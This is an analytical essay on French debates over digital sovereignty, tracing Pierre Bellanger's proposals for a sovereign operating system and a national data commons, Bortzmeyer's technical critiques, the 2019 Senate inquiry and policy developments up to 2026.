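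Bortzmeyer thought it would be more reasonable to adapt existing free software, such as Debian for office computers, Replicant for phones and OpenWrt for the boxes that connect homes to the internet. The LinuxFr article lists precedents in Andalusia and Argentina, both derived from Debian. France had its own in CLIP, a secure Linux-based system that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had been developing since 2005 for operators of vital infrastructure. Bortzmeyer complained that nobody in the Assemblée had mentioned it. Batho's speech about a Linux kernel, given three days after Bortzmeyer first published his article, largely meets his point about scale but does not explain what the state would add to Linux.

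Bortzmeyer thought this was the real political question, and he tried to answer it for the deputies. A sovereign system might stop personal data from going to Google and offer strong encryption that anyone could use. It might also have back doors so that the state could read messages, or filters to enforce copyright. He saw a contradiction between these two sets of functions, because the first protects citizens from everyone, including the state, while the second gives the state access. So he asked whose sovereignty the deputies had in mind.

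The committee's debate suggests that the deputies had not settled this. On the evening it adopted the request for a report, Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, who had signed Martin-Lalande's amendment, also proposed that manufacturers give investigators rapid, but not permanent, access to encrypted devices when a case required it. Lemaire replied that this meant building in a weakness that criminals and foreign agencies could also find, and Kosciusko-Morizet withdrew the proposal. If it had passed, it would presumably have applied to a French operating system too, and engineers would have had a good reason to avoid one.

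Bortzmeyer's last objection was that nobody had asked for the system. North Korea can make people use Red Star, its own adaptation of Linux, but the French state would have to persuade them, and he doubted that they would install something to please Pierre Bellanger. He noted that the few deputies who answered their e-mail did so from Yahoo or Gmail addresses, and that the education ministry had just signed an agreement with Microsoft. The objection is serious for a consumer product but less so for public offices, where the employer chooses the software.

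He imagined five outcomes. The mildest was that everyone would forget the idea within a month. Three others were a foreign system with a French cockerel as its logo, an expensive failure like the sovereign cloud, and a compulsory system full of back doors. He thought the best outcome, public money for existing free projects, was the least likely.

ANSSI's director general, Guillaume Poupard, called the sovereign operating system "nonsense", according to the LinuxFr article, and rejected the idea of a system stuffed with "filth" for the intelligence services. His opinion carries particular weight because his own agency was building CLIP, a hardened system for a few sensitive users, and he had no commercial reason to protect American firms. He was not hostile to the larger aim, and in the same month he published an essay called *Towards European Digital Sovereignty*. He evidently saw no contradiction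 between building CLIP and scorning a national operating system.

Supporters answered some of this. Besides Batho's speech and the complaint in *Le Point*, the Socialist deputy Christophe Premat asked the government, in *Question écrite n° 101880*, to consider making free software compulsory in public administration. He wrote that the digital Republic law had shown the need for a sovereign operating system, and that free software would help to avoid surveillance. Bortzmeyer was unimpressed by the claim of misunderstanding. He wrote that he had looked for a published description of the project, and he asked anyone who knew of one to send him the address.

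### The dispute over Google Chrome

On 6 May 2016 *Le Monde* published an opinion piece alleging that Google had secretly changed the internet by having its browser, Chrome, replace the official directory of internet names with Google's own.

The directory is the domain name system, or DNS. To open lemonde.fr, a browser needs the server's numerical address, which it gets from a resolver, a program usually run by the internet provider. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it starts at the root, the top of the system, which directs it to the servers for names ending in .fr, and these direct it to the servers for lemonde.fr. Whoever controls the root can decide which endings exist and where they lead. A browser that quietly switched its users to a private root would have given Google great power over what they could reach.

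Bortzmeyer tested the claim in a few minutes, as he explains in *Google Chrome et son utilisation du DNS* (2016). He opened Chrome, tried to visit a site and recorded his machine's DNS traffic with tcpdump. The request went to a root server that had nothing to do with Google. He had set up his machine to use an experimental alternative root, and Chrome used it because it consults whatever resolver the user has configured. He tested only one machine, but the way many companies name their internal sites also supports his conclusion. They use private endings such as .corp, which only their own resolvers recognise and which would stop working if Chrome used a different one.

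Bortzmeyer found other errors. The authors described .google as Google's root, although it is a domain ending like .fr. Two of them worked for Open-Root, a company with a commercial interest in alternative roots, whose website had made a similar claim about the address 8.8.8.8. That address belongs to Google's public resolver, which people have to choose to use. Their published reply cited the resolver's existence as proof but included no recording of Chrome contacting a Google root. Bortzmeyer was right on the technical question.

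The evidence for Bellanger's part in the article is a later remark by the same critic. In a November 2016 review of *Quand le digital défie l'État de droit*, by the lawyer Olivier Iteanu, Bortzmeyer (2016) attributed the piece to Bellanger and counted him among people with very little credibility. He was annoyed partly because Google's market share gave it real power, which critics could attack without inventing anything. The mistake makes Bellanger's technical claims harder to take on trust, though it does not affect his arguments about tax or lock-in. The sovereign operating system had depended on such trust because it had no specification for engineers to examine. The damage seems to have been small outside engineering circles. Iteanu had cited Bellanger in his book that same year, and the Senate invited Bellanger back in 2019.

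## The argument restated in 2019 and tested by events to 2026

On 16 May 2019 Bellanger testified under oath as the first witness before a Senate inquiry into digital sovereignty. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur la souveraineté numérique* (Longuet, 2019) contains the transcript. Gérard Longuet, a conservative senator, was the inquiry's rapporteur and Bellanger's most persistent questioner. The chairman, Franck Montaugé, noted that neither the Commissariat nor the sovereign operating system had been created, and asked whether the situation had worsened. Bellanger answered that awareness had grown since the Snowden affair but that all the work remained to be done.

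Bellanger's remedy was new, but his diagnosis had barely changed since 2014. He now had a pun for jobs that disappear in one country and reappear in another: the social networks are in California and the "plans sociaux", the French term for mass redundancies, are in Picardy.

### Data as territory

Bellanger told the senators that public authority needs a population, a territory with borders and a common rule, and that the network has none of them. He assumed that the inherited idea of sovereignty still fit digital technology, and looked for a digital equivalent of each element. The philosopher Thierry Ménissier observes in *Les formes imparfaites de la souveraineté numérique* (2021) that people often assume it no longer fits.

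Bellanger identified data as the territory. French law has protected personal data since 1978, but he read it as treating each item as information about only the person it comes from. An appointment concerns everyone who attends it, and an address book, as Martin-Lalande had argued in 2016, concerns everyone listed in it. If a woman with 200 contacts lets an application read her address book, it gets information about 200 people who haven't consented. The same thing happened in the Cambridge Analytica affair, which Bellanger mentioned for other reasons. About 300,000 people installed a quiz application on Facebook, and through them it collected data on up to 87 million.

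Bellanger therefore wanted a "sovereign commons", a legal status for the linked data of all of a nation's citizens. Each person would keep the right to correct or erase data, but nobody could dispose of the data alone. This was a clear break from January 2014, when he had asked the Senate for individual ownership. The subject still divided opinion in France. Only six months before the hearing, Bellanger and Koenig (2018) had debated a property right in *Données personnelles*.

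Bellanger's comparison of data to a ball of wool works well as an argument against individual consent, but it also causes trouble for a national commons, because the links between people's data cross borders. A Strasbourg doctor's address book, for example, contains many Germans. Bellanger proposed that the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, could become a data agency and negotiate common rules with its German counterpart. Extending this approach to all 27 countries in the European Union would require either up to 351 bilateral agreements or a single European law, which already existed.

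Bellanger wanted encryption to serve as the border. Companies that collect data in France would have to use "sovereign" encryption protocols, store the data in France and send it abroad only in encrypted form. He left the details to the law and did not explain who would hold the keys, although the plan depends on this. A foreign map service has to read a driver's position to give her directions, so it would stop working without the key, but giving it the key would open the border. A key held by the French state would raise Bortzmeyer's 2016 question of whose sovereignty the system would protect. Bellanger's own example shows the difficulty, because strong encryption also protected the people who circulated a list marking several dozen French people for death. He complained that in 2016 the state could not get the list removed from an encrypted messaging service.

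The third element, the common rule, would apply to foreign operating systems. France would not give up American or Chinese phones, but their makers would have to build French rules into the software. As his one concrete example, Bellanger proposed that no application could obtain a user's address book without express authorisation to ask for it. He compared this to a toy made in China and sold by an American shop, which still has to carry a European label.

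This plan is much more practical than a French operating system. Apple and Google would continue to write and pay for the software, and users would not have to switch. It therefore avoids the two most damaging objections from 2016, the cost and the lack of customers. France would instead need bargaining power. Bellanger assured the senators that foreign companies had accepted such terms in every other country that had asked. That is untrue, since Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010 rather than continue censoring it, and France is a far smaller market.

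### The senators' objections

Longuet doubted that the public wanted this protection. He said people hand over their data cheerfully because the service is immediate and the risk is vague, and he asked whether the commons would be compulsory. Bellanger cited seat belts, helmets and vaccination, and said that in a democracy people may harm themselves but not others. He added that till receipts can now help to predict colon cancer, and that insurers can design policies from the health data of people with similar profiles. This was his best answer of the day, because it showed that a shopper who gives away her receipts helps an insurer to set the price for strangers who resemble her, so her consent alone is not enough. When Longuet remarked that the founder of a free radio station had become very trusting of the state, Bellanger said he preferred to be under the control of a state in which he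 could vote.

Patrick Chaize asked why the sovereign cloud had failed and how France could avoid failing again. Bellanger said that such clouds run on servers of foreign brands, which fall under the Patriot Act and the Cloud Act, so nothing really protects the data. He was mistaken about the Cloud Act, which applies to service providers under American jurisdiction. A French company doesn't come under that jurisdiction by buying American servers. His answer also doesn't explain the failure, which Longuet attributes to a lack of customers. Longuet notes that the state had left out OVH, a French company that was already large in the field. The state reportedly lost 56 million euros. OVH became Europe's leading cloud company without subsidies.

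Rachel Mazuir questioned Bellanger's claim that France had all the engineers it needed, saying that only about 70 per cent of trainees finished their courses and that public agencies struggled to recruit. Bellanger retreated to the narrower claim that ANSSI could write France's encryption protocols without foreign help. That is easier to believe, but it leaves open who would check that thousands of applications complied with the rules.

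Sylvie Robert pointed out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law in force since May 2018, already protected people. Bellanger welcomed it but called consent under it a parody of law, because people still clicked without thinking. He also doubted that anyone outside Europe would recognise its fines. He had a point about consent, but he overstated the gap in the law. The GDPR gives rights to the people in an address book as well as to its owner. But those people rarely know who has their details, and the French regulator, the CNIL, is short of staff. It had 215 posts in 2019, compared with more than 700 at its German counterparts, and each complaint handler had over 600 cases, according to Longuet. More inspectors would have helped these people sooner than a new legal status for data.

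His doubt about fines now looks mistaken. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, 530 million euros under the GDPR for transferring Europeans' data to China. Large foreign companies have subsidiaries and customers in Europe, so a regulator can put pressure on them without a foreign court's help.

### Ten machines and eleven

Bellanger again used a calculation to explain the power of networks, but he changed it from his 2014 version. In a network of ten machines, he said, each machine has a value of 10², or 100. An eleventh machine raises the value of each to 11², or 121, so the network grows by 10 per cent and each machine's value by 21 per cent.

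Under Metcalfe's law, 100 and 121 are the values of the whole network. To find the value per machine, one divides by the number of machines:

- with ten machines, 100 / 10 = 10
- with eleven machines, 121 / 11 = 11

Each machine therefore gains 10 per cent. If each machine were worth the square of the total, a rule nobody uses, the whole network would be worth the cube, and its value would rise 33 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,331.

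The slip matters because a user choosing between two networks cares about what membership is worth to her. Facebook had 2.4 billion monthly users in 2019, and France had about 67 million people. By the usual rule, membership of Facebook was worth about 36 times as much as membership of a French network that every inhabitant had joined. By Bellanger's version, it was worth nearly 1,300 times as much. Membership of Facebook is worth more by either calculation, so the slip doesn't change his conclusion, but it greatly exaggerates the gap given by an already crude rule.

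He also told the senators that machines and software together become 43,000 billion times more effective every twenty years. That is a million times the improvement Grötschel had found over fifteen years for one planning problem.

### What the Senate report adopted

The inquiry reported on 1 October 2019. Longuet shared Bellanger's alarm. He wrote that digital sovereignty was a national duty and that France had no clear overall strategy for it. His main proposals were a temporary national forum, lasting two years at most, and a law every three years to set priorities and let parliament monitor them. The sovereign commons was not among his main proposals.

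Several of Longuet's proposals resembled Bellanger's but worked differently. Bellanger wanted to tax companies where they collect data, and Longuet wanted an international agreement to tax them where people consume their services. This would also have raised revenue in France, without counting data. Longuet recommended that companies pool industrial data in "data commons", with the state as a trusted intermediary. Despite the similar name, this was a voluntary exchange between firms to help French artificial intelligence (AI), and it gave citizens no joint rights. He also asked the government to study whether large platforms should have to exchange messages and data with their competitors, a requirement Bellanger had not asked for. Such a rule would weaken the network effect directly, because members of a small network could then reach members of the big one.

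Longuet called compulsory storage of data in France an imperfect solution because, as Morin-Desailly had told Bellanger in 2014, it does not prevent American authorities from accessing it. European law had also banned such requirements for non-personal data, except on grounds of public security. He preferred to store sensitive data with French or European companies that were not subject to foreign laws.

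He rejected building an operating system from scratch because it would be too expensive and unlikely to find buyers against Google and Apple. Even Microsoft had failed to break into the phone market. Longuet noticed that Bellanger, too, seemed to have changed his mind. By then the 2014 idea had other defenders. The law professor Pauline Türk told the inquiry that Europe needed its own operating system and search engine, and Benoît Thieulin, a former head of the national digital council, compared doing without a European operating system to fighting a war without tanks or rifles.

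The annex to Longuet's report contains the government study that the digital Republic law of 2016 had called for. The study includes figures from April 2017, so officials finished it at least three months late. They concluded that the state did not need a Commissariat à la souveraineté numérique to protect its own systems, because existing departments could do this if ministers wanted them to. They thought a team of about a dozen experts under the prime minister might help the wider economy, but that even this would be unnecessary if the European Union took charge.

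The officials also thought a sovereign operating system for the general public was an illusion, but they gave an encouraging example of a more modest approach. ANSSI had adapted the open version of Android into a secure system for official phones, with about ten full-time staff across the agency and the ministries that used it. Police officers and gendarmes already had 10,000 of these devices, and the target for 2017 was 70,000. CLIP, the agency's more ambitious system for computers, had only a few hundred users after eight years. Bellanger told the Senate that the gendarmerie's use of free software was an excellent model.

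### When Washington switches off the software

In a speech in November 2019, Bellanger warned that the United States could cut a country off from software, citing Adobe in Venezuela. The previous month Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, had announced that it would close its Venezuelan customers' accounts to comply with American sanctions. It dropped the plan within weeks, after the US government granted it a licence. The episode still supports his warning, because the customers' access depended on an American official's decision.

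A stronger case followed on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make the American AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis that describes the episode. A European firm that had built a product on one of them would have been without it for nineteen days, whatever its contract promised. It is unclear how many European firms were affected. The order is good evidence that Washington can use AI to put pressure on its allies, but weak evidence that it would, because the order was aimed at a company's models and not at a foreign country. It also supports the answer Bellanger gave when Mazuir asked whether America really controlled its technology giants. He had told the senators that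 the two sides quarrel, but the state is sovereign.

Bellanger's 2019 remedies, a sovereign commons and encryption, protect data but would not have kept a foreign service running. A country that loses such a service needs a substitute, such as a model it has already downloaded and can run on its own machines. The national system he had abandoned would at least have kept working. In the same speech he called AI "assisted intelligence". If people come to do much of their thinking with a machine's help, losing it will harm them more than losing Photoshop would.

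### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The market for cloud computing has gone largely as Bellanger feared. The research firm Synergy estimated in July 2025 that European companies had about 15 per cent of their home market, down from 29 per cent in 2017. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70 per cent. European companies' sales grew over the period, but the American companies' grew much faster. This fits his account of linked services, but the Americans' much larger investment would explain it equally well.

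The European Union now has rules for foreign operating systems, which were the centre of Bellanger's 2019 plan. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple 500 million euros under the act for preventing developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple has complied reluctantly and withheld some new features from European users. Bellanger was right that a government can change an American operating system from outside. But it took a market of 450 million people, and the law is meant to promote competition, not to create a national territory of data.

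The French state has meanwhile built some software itself. La Suite numérique is a set of office tools for civil servants, and includes Tchap, a messaging service that Longuet had praised in 2019. In January 2026 the government announced that its video-conferencing tool, Visio, would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom across the state by 2027. The state can tell its staff to use these tools, an advantage that a French system for the public would have lacked. The government has also announced a digital sovereignty observatory to track France's dependence on foreign technology, a much smaller project than the Commissariat of 2016, which was supposed to build something.

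Bellanger's forecast about middle-class jobs, which he repeated to the Senate in 2019, has been his least accurate. French unemployment was about 10 per cent in 2014 and stayed below 8 per cent in 2025. Managers and professionals, the group he worried about most, grew from about a sixth of the workforce to more than a fifth. AI that can do much office work is very recent, so employment figures for 2025 would hardly show its effects. If it does destroy those jobs, he will have been right about the outcome, but he will have predicted it more than a decade too early and attributed it to a different technology.

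### Agreement and influence

Much of this policy is consistent with Bellanger's argument but did not come from it. The free-software association April had campaigned for tools like La Suite numérique on its own grounds, and European competition officials had their own reasons for regulating Apple. Bellanger's influence is easiest to trace in the government study of 2017. The officials conducting it interviewed him, listed his book first in their bibliography and set out to examine its complaint, which they quoted, that the French are "subordinated" on their own networks. They then rejected his proposed institution and operating system. Longuet also credits the book with helping to popularise the concept of digital sovereignty, but took little else from it.

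A week after Bellanger's hearing, Claire Landais, the secretary-general for defence and national security, defined digital sovereignty for the inquiry as the capacity to remain master of "our choices, our decisions and our values". The similarity to Bellanger's "mastery of our destiny" can mislead, because her wording is closer to the subtitle of an October 2018 report by a French research ethics committee, which refers to remaining masters of our choices and our values.
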